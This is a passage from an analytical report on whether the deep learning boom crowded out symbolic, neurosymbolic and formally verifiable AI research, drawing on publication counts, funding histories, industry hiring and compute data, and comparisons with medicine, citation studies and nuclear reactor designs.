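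These moves are closer to evidence of crowding out than any paper count, because a researcher who moves to AI has less time for the old field, and the theory group includes formal methods for verification. Lu and colleagues describe the typical switcher as mid-career, but they measure age in years since the first paper and put the peak at 31.8, so the researchers most likely to move are very experienced. The figures don't show how many of those who moved had worked on verification, or whether students replaced them.

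For another result, the one the paper's title refers to, Lu and colleagues treated each noun as an idea. They counted an idea as established once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. New ideas surged after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest, and again after the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Both surges faded. The number of living ideas eventually fell below the growth curve that Lu and colleagues had fitted to it, and the shortfall was larger after the Transformer than after AlexNet. They conclude that stronger breakthroughs use up the variety that the next one will need.

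Nouns are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. AI gained new nouns faster than the rest of computer science and lost fewer of them, which doesn't suggest that it is running out of ideas. A noun also counts as still in use if it appears in just ten papers a year, so a research area could lose most of its people without showing a decline on this measure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about language models.

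Lu and colleagues also looked at 73,089 peer reviews. Between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. They suggest that many newcomers have become reviewers and that more papers fall outside reviewers' expertise. But the reviews from before 2021 all come from a single conference, so part of the fall could reflect the change in conferences. Even if the fall is real, a fast-growing field can struggle to find expert reviewers whether or not it is getting narrower.

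Some conferences have responded to the shortage of reviewers by asking authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this policy with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers per round while the others submit about two. In the simulation, reviewers give higher scores to papers close to their own interests. If all scientists are equally available, the five prolific ones make up 5% of the reviewing pool. Under the strongest version of the policy, they make up about 34%, and the accepted papers cluster around their interests.

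The simulation shows how a sensible rule could narrow a field. But it represents low quality as work outside the author's expertise, and its reviewers penalise distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as low quality. With reviewers like that, giving more power to five similar people will narrow almost any field. Lu and colleagues chose these numbers by hand and present the result as an illustration, not a prediction.

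### Benchmarks and the methods that stopped growing

Neither study explains how a research community comes to concentrate on one method. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, attribute much of this concentration to benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared task with a dataset and a score, such as the percentage of images a program labels correctly. Researchers compete for the best score. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from the history of the field and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

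In their account, the field adopted benchmarks because symbolic AI had disappointed its funders. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules written by specialists. These programs worked on narrow tasks but failed badly outside them. In 1985 a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed that researchers compete on data they had not seen. The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition. A statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one that year and won clearly the next.

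Symbolic AI began to lose ground about 25 years before the deep learning boom, and a government agency influenced this more than technology companies did. Scaling did not cause the original decline, but critics can argue that it kept symbolic AI from recovering.

For the next two decades, research remained varied even as the field used benchmarks. Data and computing power were limited, so several methods achieved similar scores, and each was popular for a time. That variety ended after AlexNet. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older network, and graphics chips made it possible to train. Papers on neural networks began rising rapidly in 2013, while Koch and Peterson found that publication rates for the other methods stayed flat. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a research community organised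 around one approach and one standard of success.

Koch and Peterson write that the other methods effectively faded away, but explain in a footnote that a constant number of papers amounts to a loss of relevance in a field growing exponentially. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, omits this qualification and describes the methods as having "rapidly faded away". Whether the constant number of papers means these methods were crowded out depends on whether they would have grown without the boom.

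The methods in this comparison were also mostly statistical ones, such as support vector machines, which separate data into classes with the widest possible margin. Today's critics want to revive few of them. But some were easier to check than a deep network. People can read a small decision tree, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees about their errors.

The argument about incentives applies more directly to verifiable designs. If researchers need a record score to publish in a good venue, their safest plan is to improve the best existing method slightly. A program that is two points less accurate but comes with a proof of safety gets no credit for the proof. In 2017, after two researchers compared deep learning to alchemy because it lacked a theory, Yann LeCun replied that preferring worse methods because we understand them is like looking for lost keys under a street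 light when you dropped them elsewhere. His point is fair as far as accuracy goes, but it is less convincing when the user needs a guarantee.

Benchmarks can also help an unfashionable approach gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried a stigma, until striking results on a familiar benchmark changed people's minds. On this view, a verifiable design that scored well would be welcome too. But a benchmark helps only designs whose strengths it measures, and a high score doesn't always indicate a better method. *Position* (2026), which calls for machine learning to value ideas over rankings, cites evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains.

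### Papers on neurosymbolic AI and formal verification

Direct counts of the alternatives depend heavily on how people search. Colelough and Regli (2025) found 957 publications on neurosymbolic AI since 1970, including 53 from 2020 and 236 from 2023. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) also reports a steep rise, but its search of Google Scholar and ResearchGate with a few keywords found only 55 papers from 2023. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used a stricter search, counting only original research at leading AI conferences, and classified about 45 papers from roughly a decade.

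Growth in these counts is more reliable than their size. The number of publications Colelough and Regli counted grew about 4.5-fold in three years, or some 65% a year. The five leading AI conferences mentioned earlier grew a little under tenfold between 2014 and 2024, or about 25% a year. The periods and databases differ, but neurosymbolic AI's share of AI research probably rose in those three years. It was still tiny, as those 236 publications worldwide equal about 2% of what the five conferences alone published in 2024.

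More recent figures exist for particular areas. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews 103 papers from 2019 to early 2026, a respectable number for one application of an approach said to be neglected. These counts fit the complaint that the approach is growing quickly but remains very small, which is milder than Marcus's remark about oxygen.

The shares in Lu and colleagues' study are not much help in tracking formal verification. Lu and colleagues place formal methods under theory, along with quantum computing, graph algorithms and many other topics, and theory's share of computer science has shrunk. But a paper that proves something about a neural network might fall under adversarial robustness, which they count as AI, so verification could have grown while theory shrank. The database they used has a separate category for formal methods in verification, and a yearly count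 of the papers in it would be an easy first test of the critics' claim.

### What publications leave out

Counts of neurosymbolic papers miss some of the most successful hybrids. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is usually described as a triumph of deep learning, but Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) list it as a neurosymbolic technique in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* because it combines a neural network with a symbolic tree search. Keyword searches in general have this problem. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) had to widen its search because researchers who combine logic with deep learning may never use the word "neurosymbolic". Similarly, a paper on a language model that writes proofs for a checker would probably make research look more concentrated on language models, even though some critics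 are asking for exactly this kind of checker.

Companies also don't publish much of their work. Publications understate how concentrated research is if that work consists mostly of larger language models, but overstate it if companies are privately adding solvers and checkers to their products. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, since a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a student's project on logic programming may each produce one paper. Figures for spending and hiring avoid that problem.

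Publication records also can't establish why research became concentrated. The OECD essay acknowledges that a focus on deep learning may have saved researchers from dead ends. Klinger and colleagues add that diversity may have little value if it exists only because academics lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. They suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change. That would be better than comparing averages, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of companies' incentives from the merits of deep learning.

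## Money, computing power and people: who funds which approach

Symbolic AI was generously funded for years, mostly in the 1980s, while neural networks struggled for support. The positions reversed after 2012, and companies have since spent far more on neural networks than anyone ever spent on symbolic AI. Funding for neurosymbolic AI has almost certainly grown during the boom too, though it started from very little. The main argument that the boom hurt the alternatives is that it drew away researchers and computing power, which are harder to expand than budgets.

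### When symbolic AI had the money

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US military paid for both approaches. The Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. The Navy and the Air Force also supported early work by Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple networks cannot do.

For example, a single unit can't detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where each input x is 0 or 1. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem, but few researchers knew a good way to train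 one until the 1980s.

Many people took the book to mean that neural networks were a dead end, and support for them dried up. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in the journal *Social Studies of Science* that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own authorities and way of allocating resources. Researchers close to the subject could still interpret the results differently. Critics now accuse neural network research of crowding out symbolic AI, and if Olazaran is right, roughly the reverse happened then.

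In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which the machine derives answers from facts and rules. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at about 100 young engineers. *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopedia article that counts two more years, gives a little under ¥57 billion but only about $320 million. The yen totals are close, but the dollar totals differ because the first source converts at 130 yen to the dollar and the second at almost 180.

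Japan's Fifth Generation project partly met its technical goals, but its momentum soon faded, and in the 1990s the ministry put a similar amount of money into a neural network project. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven called the original plan the most valuable part, rather than the computers the project spent a decade building, because the plan collected the views of leading experts and passed them on to Japanese industry.

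The Japanese project alarmed the US government. DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Symbolic AI received only part of this money, because the programme funded chips and new computer designs as well as an automated assistant for pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of a history of the programme, DARPA tried at least eight management schemes and repeatedly changed the goals. After about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a larger initiative on supercomputers and networks.

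Strategic Computing had led to few civilian products by 2003. Federal agencies and defence contractors took 90% of the parallel computers made by Thinking Machines, the company most closely associated with the programme. The reviewer, John Alic, still thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because its aims were so mixed that there are few ways to measure its success.

Cyc received less money but much more time. Lenat's earlier programs had used rules of thumb to search for discoveries. These did well at first but then stopped finding new ones. He concluded that the programs lacked common sense, and planned to write down enough of it by hand for a system to learn the rest by reading and doing its own experiments. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project used $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million statements, but the breakthrough that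 Lenat kept predicting never came. The statements cost less than $7 each, but adding more of them was never enough. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years of work.

### Did symbolic AI have its chance?

The three efforts cost about $1.6 billion in total, or a little over $4 billion at today's prices. The British government also had its own programme, and three European computer companies ran a joint research centre in Munich. Symbolic AI therefore had its chance, with money, government support, specially built hardware and, in Cyc's case, four decades.

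Critics can still make the narrower complaint that symbolic AI may have had its chance too early. Neural networks had also had chances before 2012, and an official reviewing them in 1995 could have pointed to decades of work and few products. They later succeeded mostly because hardware got faster. Faster computers alone would not have helped Cyc much, because its progress was limited by how quickly people could write statements. But logic solvers have improved a great deal since the 1980s, and a hybrid system can now learn much of what Lenat's staff had to write by hand.

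The recovery of neural networks is also awkward for critics because it cost so little. Three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games. If a neglected approach can win a major contest that cheaply, a lack of billions is a poor explanation for why another hasn't. However, people remember neural networks because they recovered, and nobody knows which other approaches would have recovered with a little more help. Neural networks also had a few patient supporters, such as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which in 2004 began funding a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers. This fits Acemoglu's suggestion that researchers with unusual beliefs can keep an alternative alive when it doesn't pay.

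### Industry's share of money and talent

Corporate investment in AI rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. These totals include takeovers, which change who owns a company but don't necessarily pay for research. Private investment, such as venture capital, is a better guide to research funding, and it reached $344.7 billion in 2025. At that rate, investors put as much into AI every five days as the three symbolic efforts cost in total at today's prices.

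Nearly half of the private money, $170.9 billion, went to generative AI, which produces things like text, images and code and consists almost entirely of neural networks. The other half did not all go to alternatives, since most AI for driving or for reading medical scans also relies on neural networks.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's growing role in *Science* in 2023, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* sets out their main results:

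| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs' jobs | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences (at least one industry author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Best results on 20 benchmarks (alone or with universities) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Largest models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

Industry's share of large models grew far more than its share of papers, as one would expect if its main advantage is computing power, because a paper can be produced without the computing power that a very large model requires. The trend in models has continued. Stanford HAI reports that of 95 notable models the research group Epoch AI identified in 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. Epoch AI chooses models for reasons such as record performance, historical significance or many citations. A small system with a proof of safety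 could easily be left off the list, so the count is better evidence of who leads in scaling than of who works on which approach.

The trend in where new AI PhDs take jobs has reversed since the *Science* study. In the United States and Canada, industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies hired about as many in 2024 (288) as in 2022 (280), but the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. That number was 42 in 2015, so it more than tripled over a period when industry's share was mostly rising. These figures cover all of AI, and the rise in academic jobs could consist entirely of people who train neural networks.

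New PhDs can't immediately replace senior staff. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies were hiring eight times as many AI researchers away from US computer science faculties as in 2006, but without the starting number, this doesn't show how many researchers universities lost. Brookings also cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which found that such departures lead to fewer new local start-ups. Ahmed is also concerned that professors who leave no longer train the next generation.

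It is less clear that these departures hurt verifiable AI in particular. If companies mainly recruit experts in neural networks, logicians and verification specialists will make up a larger share of those who stay. University research would then become smaller but more varied. A study of what each departing professor worked on could distinguish this outcome from the loss that critics fear.

### The gap in computing power

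Ahmed and colleagues compared company and university models tested on ImageNet, a set of labelled images, and found that in 2021 the industry models were on average 29 times larger. Size is only a rough measure of computing power, and some academics use small models because their question doesn't require a large one. Canada's national platform for research computing provides more direct evidence. Academic demand for its graphics chips had risen 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of that demand. Researchers who expect to receive a fraction of what they request may ask for more than they need, but this probably doesn't explain a shortfall of 80%.

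Public plans to close the gap are small compared with private investment. A US task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computers and data. That is about $430 million a year, or 0.1% of private AI investment in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

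How much the gap matters depends on the alternative. Most logic solvers run on ordinary processors, so a shortage of graphics chips may barely affect a group that works on them. A group that wants to prove something about a large neural network, or to train a hybrid that can compete with one, needs the same chips as everybody else. The shortage therefore affects some of the work most relevant to safety, because developers can learn little about large networks from a method tested only on small ones.

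In Eastwood's *Study: Industry Now Dominates AI Research*, Thompson gives a deeper reason why academics struggle to contribute, which is that AI work is harder to divide than drug research. Universities can identify a new target for a drug at reasonable cost, and companies then pay for the clinical trials, whereas new functions in a system like ChatGPT have to build on the whole existing model. But some of the designs that critics want can be developed separately. A university can write a proof checker or a shield without owning the network that it will supervise. External checkers may therefore be one of the few parts of advanced AI where universities and companies could still divide the work as they do in drug research.

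### Who funds the alternatives now

Governments still support verifiable and neurosymbolic AI. DARPA has a programme on neurosymbolic systems with assurances about their behaviour, and the British research agency ARIA has funded systems with mathematical guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a neurosymbolic project funded by the Genesis Mission, a US effort to speed up science with AI.

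In one of the project's two trials, neural networks check images of welds for defects such as cracks and pores. A knowledge graph, which stores facts and rules as a web of connections, links pores to possible causes, such as moving the electrode too fast. The system can then recommend a change and show the connections it followed, and a person decides whether to make it. People can therefore read the system's reasoning, but nothing proves that the network interpreted the image correctly.

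The Genesis Mission as a whole is much broader. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will go to research awards, datasets and facilities at several agencies. The pledge covers AI of any design in science, so only the part that reaches projects like Penn State's counts as support for an alternative to scaling.

Private investors have also shown some interest. In June 2026 Scaled Cognition, a Californian company promising AI that doesn't make things up, raised $100 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*). The Wall Street Journal put the company's value at about $750 million. Scaled Cognition argues that developers have to design reliability into a model and can't add it afterwards, which is close to what critics of scaling believe. Banks, insurers and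 health care companies already use its product.

But a company can promise reliability without proving it, and can pursue it with a neural network alone. The investment is good evidence that customers will pay for fewer errors. It would be evidence of support for verifiable designs only if outsiders could check the model's answers against a specification, or at least follow how it reached them.

For an AI start-up, $100 million is a lot. Only 344 of the 5,505 private investments in AI in 2025 were that large, according to Stanford HAI. Of the 3,499 newly funded AI companies in the same data, 311 were in generative AI. Marcus's remark that investors leave no oxygen for anything else is therefore too strong if "anything else" means products other than chatbots. It may be nearly right about designs, because a new company that sells software for reading X-rays, for example, probably uses a neural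 network too.

Other companies are harder to classify. Harmonic and Axiom train models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They count as alternatives if verifiable outputs are enough, but they also depend on large neural networks. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded, is developing systems that learn how the physical world behaves, as an alternative to language models. Those systems are still neural networks, so funding AMI Labs makes AI research more varied without necessarily making AI easier to verify. Adding up the investments in all such companies would therefore give a large total for "alternatives to scaling" but reveal little about the support for verification.

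### Have the alternatives lost money or people?

These sums cover very different things, and only a few of them are specific to one approach:

| Funding | Date | Sum, not adjusted for inflation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | 1982–92 | $417 million | Parallel computers for logic programming |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Symbolic AI, chips, computer designs and military uses |
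| Cyc | From 1984 | $200 million | Handwritten common sense |
| Google's spending on DeepMind | 2019 | About $1.5 billion | One company's AI laboratory |
| US federal awards for AI | 2024 | $5.9 billion | All approaches |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $344.7 billion | All approaches, including $170.9 billion for generative AI |
| Scaled Cognition | June 2026 | $100 million | One company that promises reliable AI |
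| US pledge for AI in science | July 2026 | $5 billion | All approaches |

Testing directly whether scaling has crowded out other approaches would require yearly funding figures for symbolic, neurosymbolic and verification research from before 2012 until now. Totals for all of AI can't replace these figures, but they show how far the alternatives' share would have had to fall for their funding to shrink.

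US federal awards for AI grew from about $80 million in 2013 to $5.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. If half of the 2013 money went to symbolic AI and formal verification, 0.7% of the 2024 total would have been enough to match that $40 million. The one-half share is a guess, and the $80 million may be too low, because a 2013 grant for automated reasoning didn't necessarily mention AI. If the two fields received $200 million in 2013, they would have needed 3.4% of the 2024 total to match it. Inflation raises both percentages somewhat.

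Funding for older symbolic methods may have risen or fallen. Koch and Peterson found that the number of papers on methods other than neural networks stayed flat after 2013, which would fit roughly constant funding. Funding has very likely risen for neurosymbolic AI and for proofs about large neural networks, though perhaps more slowly than for scaling. Neurosymbolic publications grew more than fourfold between 2020 and 2023, and hardly anyone studied proofs about large neural networks before the boom. Most of the new work in both areas must have been funded.

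Sorting federal grants by method could replace much of this guesswork for the United States. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 AI grants between 2013 and 2024, and agencies such as the National Science Foundation publish summaries of what they fund. Relevant grants that were never described with the term "AI" would be difficult to find, and they matter most for the early years.

Constant funding can buy less research when salaries rise. The median federal AI grant is $304,000. If, hypothetically, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that pays for about three years of work, but if competition from technology companies raises the cost to $150,000, it pays for only about two. A verification group would then lose a third of its work with no change in its budget. This probably happens in practice, because companies recruit from the same small group of specialists. Lu and colleagues found that experienced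 computer scientists have moved into AI, which is consistent with this, though some of them may have gone on to verify AI systems.

Work on the alternatives has also benefited considerably from the boom. Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main software for building neural networks, and academics use both for free. Neurosymbolic researchers can take a trained network that cost millions and connect it to a solver. Google's spending on its AI laboratory paid for AlphaProof as well as chatbots. Researchers who need a good neural network as part of their system may well have gained more from this than they lost through higher salaries. Those who work on purely symbolic methods gained less and still had to compete for staff.

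Research is most likely to lose money outright where the total budget is shrinking. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the $5 billion for AI in science would come from agencies such as the National Science Foundation and NASA. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants from the foundation. If AI gets a protected share of a smaller budget, other research has to lose funding. That could include basic work on logic and formal methods, which doesn't always count as AI. A neurosymbolic project that does count as AI could benefit from the same decision.

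## Evidence from other sciences on concentrated research

Other sciences have also concentrated on a few leading people, projects or designs, and economists have measured some of the effects. The best evidence comes from medicine, where more outsiders publish on a subject after its leading scientist dies, and drug companies run too few trials of treatments that take a long time to test. Weaker evidence suggests that large fields make slower progress.

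Even if concentration slows discovery, it doesn't follow that researchers have neglected verifiable AI. A field that is too narrow could be missing many different ideas, most of which wouldn't work. None of these studies tests whether a specific neglected approach would have succeeded. AI is also unusual because the same method works for speech, images and text, researchers can often test a new idea within days, and firms are the largest spenders.

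### What outsiders do after a star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took the papers each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, used a program to find other papers with similar content, and counted each resulting group as a subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields, averaging about 76 papers each when the scientist died. Subfields tend to grow and then decline whether or not anyone dies, so Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who lived.

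After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, which could be chance. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number of rarely cited ones hardly changed. Most of the extra papers came from people who already worked in science but were new to the subfield.

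This is good evidence of cause and effect, because a death removes a subject's leader without making the subject any more or less promising. The stars don't seem to have kept rivals out on purpose. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel that awards National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Newcomers also seemed rarer where the star's collaborators controlled more of the funding, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

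The newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions and brought in recent ideas from elsewhere, which differs from reviving an abandoned approach. Their total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant leader may help a young field agree on its methods.

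Little of this is likely to apply to AI. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive equipment, and leave open whether their results hold for industrial research. The leading AI companies do industrial research with expensive equipment. AI also depends on a method that many thousands of people use, so the loss of any one person would change little. Fear of a famous researcher can't explain much either, since critics such as Marcus have publicly attacked scaling for years.

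A funder that accepts the result anyway should make it easier for outsiders to enter the field. It could invite people who verify aircraft software or computer chips to apply without a record in machine learning, and choose some reviewers from outside AI. But it should consider the loss to other fields, since a specialist who starts verifying neural networks will probably do less work on aircraft.

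### Projects that take too long

A company usually has to show that a cancer drug prolongs life before selling it. That takes longer if the patients would have lived for many years without the drug. Companies generally apply for a patent before the trials, and a US patent lasts 20 years, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Companies may also be impatient.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. It took three years, and a company paid for it. The other tested a treatment for early cancer. It took 18 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid. The totals for all cancers show a similar pattern:

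| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Clinical trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant parts of the body | About 10% | About 11,900 |
| Spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,400 |
| Not yet spread | About 70% | About 6,100 |
| Prevention | – | About 500 |

Budish and colleagues divided patients into 201 groups by cancer type and stage. Groups with five-year survival rates ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. That doesn't prove companies are making a mistake, because early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities, and anyone would rather have results sooner.

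Leukaemias and lymphomas provide a test of the first explanation. Regulators accept blood cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so trials can be short even if patients live for a long time. Among these cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. They had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. But where patients die quickly, and a faster measure would save little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it unlikely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

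The other test compares companies with public funders. When survival is ten percentage points higher, there are 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones, so companies avoid slow projects about one and a half times as strongly as public funders do. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and have a known sponsor, almost all had public funding. The comparison is imperfect because public funders may deliberately take on what companies leave out.

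Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with an error range of $7 billion to $172 billion. This figure does not measure the cost of companies' bias, because faster trials would be valuable even if companies were perfectly patient.

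Of all these studies, this one is closest to the critics' complaint, because it identifies a type of useful project that firms avoid. It applies to verifiable AI only if verifiable designs take longer to produce returns than scaling does. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured the delay, and AI researchers don't have to wait for patient survival data. The part of the effect that comes from patents may also be smaller in AI, because patents probably matter less there than in medicine.

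The blood cancers suggest that, besides paying for the slow work itself, a funder could develop a quick measure of success for verifiable systems. Scaling already has such measures, including the loss and benchmark scores. An equally quick one for verifiable systems could be the share of a published list of safety requirements that a system provably meets on a realistic task. There is a precedent in heart disease, where the publicly funded Framingham Heart Study showed that high blood pressure and cholesterol are major risk factors, and companies then used both as quick measures in drug trials. A single company had little reason to pay for that study, because its rivals would have benefited too.

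Improving the measure would have to improve the outcome it stands for. Levels of a protein called PSA tend to be higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers it may not prolong patients' lives. Similarly, a proof that tiny changes to an image never affect a network's answer might be easy to score but do little to make a self-driving car safer.

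### Do large fields get stuck?

If thousands of papers appear in a field every month, readers can't consider each on its merits. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) expected that readers would then rely on famous papers, and that new ideas would compete so much for attention that few could become established. They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

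Citations were indeed more concentrated in larger fields. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. The list of famous papers also changed less. The ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field published 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it published 100,000. (A correlation of 1 would mean the order didn't change at all.)

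Higher citation counts may explain part of that stability. A paper that can expect 9 citations a year will often get 6 or 12 by chance, which could move it many places in the ranking. One that can expect 900 will usually get between about 870 and 930. Top papers in large fields get far more citations than those in small fields, so chance would reorder them less even if researchers in both were equally open to new ideas.

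AI is one of the ten largest subjects that Chu and Evans plotted, but new ideas still seem to get through. Neural networks overtook their rivals within a few years of AlexNet, while the field was growing quickly. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the theory very plausible but makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning.

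Ideas that take longer to develop may have more trouble gaining recognition in large fields. Papers that eventually joined the most cited 0.1% of their field typically took about nine years to get there in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in fields with 100,000. A verifiable design that beat the best language models would probably become famous within weeks, but if it needed ten years of gradual improvement first, as neural networks once did, researchers might not work on it for that long.

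The study also can't show that size is the cause. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans concede that a young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. They couldn't rule out this explanation, although they found that size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time. In AI, the explanation would be close to Sutton's view that the field concentrated on what worked.

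### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Chu and Evans also measured disruption, meaning how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. The idea is that if a paper changes its subject, later authors will cite it and stop citing its sources. The score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is 0.4. It can range from −1 to 1.

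| Papers in the field that year | Share with a score above 0 | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) applied a score of this kind to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by practically 100% in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell by at least 79% between 1980 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, and the averages fell because many more papers with lower scores were published.

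Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that much of this decline comes from faulty records. If a database is missing a paper's list of references, it can't count the later papers that cite those references, so B and R are both 0. In the example above, all eight papers that cite the original would count as F, and its score would rise from 0.4 to 1. Missing reference lists are more common for older papers.

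A few records with missing references can have a large effect on average disruption. Suppose that papers with complete records always score 0.05 on average, and that records that have lost their references score 1. If 10% of records have lost their references, the overall average is 0.145. If better record-keeping reduces this to 1%, the average falls to about 0.06, so measured disruption drops by almost 60% even though science hasn't changed.

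Park and colleagues replied that a substantial decline remains when they leave out the papers without references. The decline is therefore probably real, but the original percentages are too uncertain to rely on. The same fault could affect the table from Chu and Evans if small fields have more incomplete records, but it would not affect their results on how concentrated citations are.

A real decline would still be weak evidence against scaling, because it began decades before the deep learning boom and covers nearly every field. Lu and colleagues found that in both computer science and structural biology, new ideas surge after a breakthrough and then fade, but both findings depend on counting nouns. For a funder, the most useful point in this literature is that small research communities may need some protection. For example, a conference on verification can judge papers that would otherwise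 compete for attention with tens of thousands of papers on neural networks, though fewer AI developers might read them.

### How one reactor design took over

Nuclear power is a rare case in which economists have studied a specific neglected design rather than diversity in general. Most reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core. Engineers also developed reactors that used gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990), experts considered light water inferior, but it came to dominate the market.

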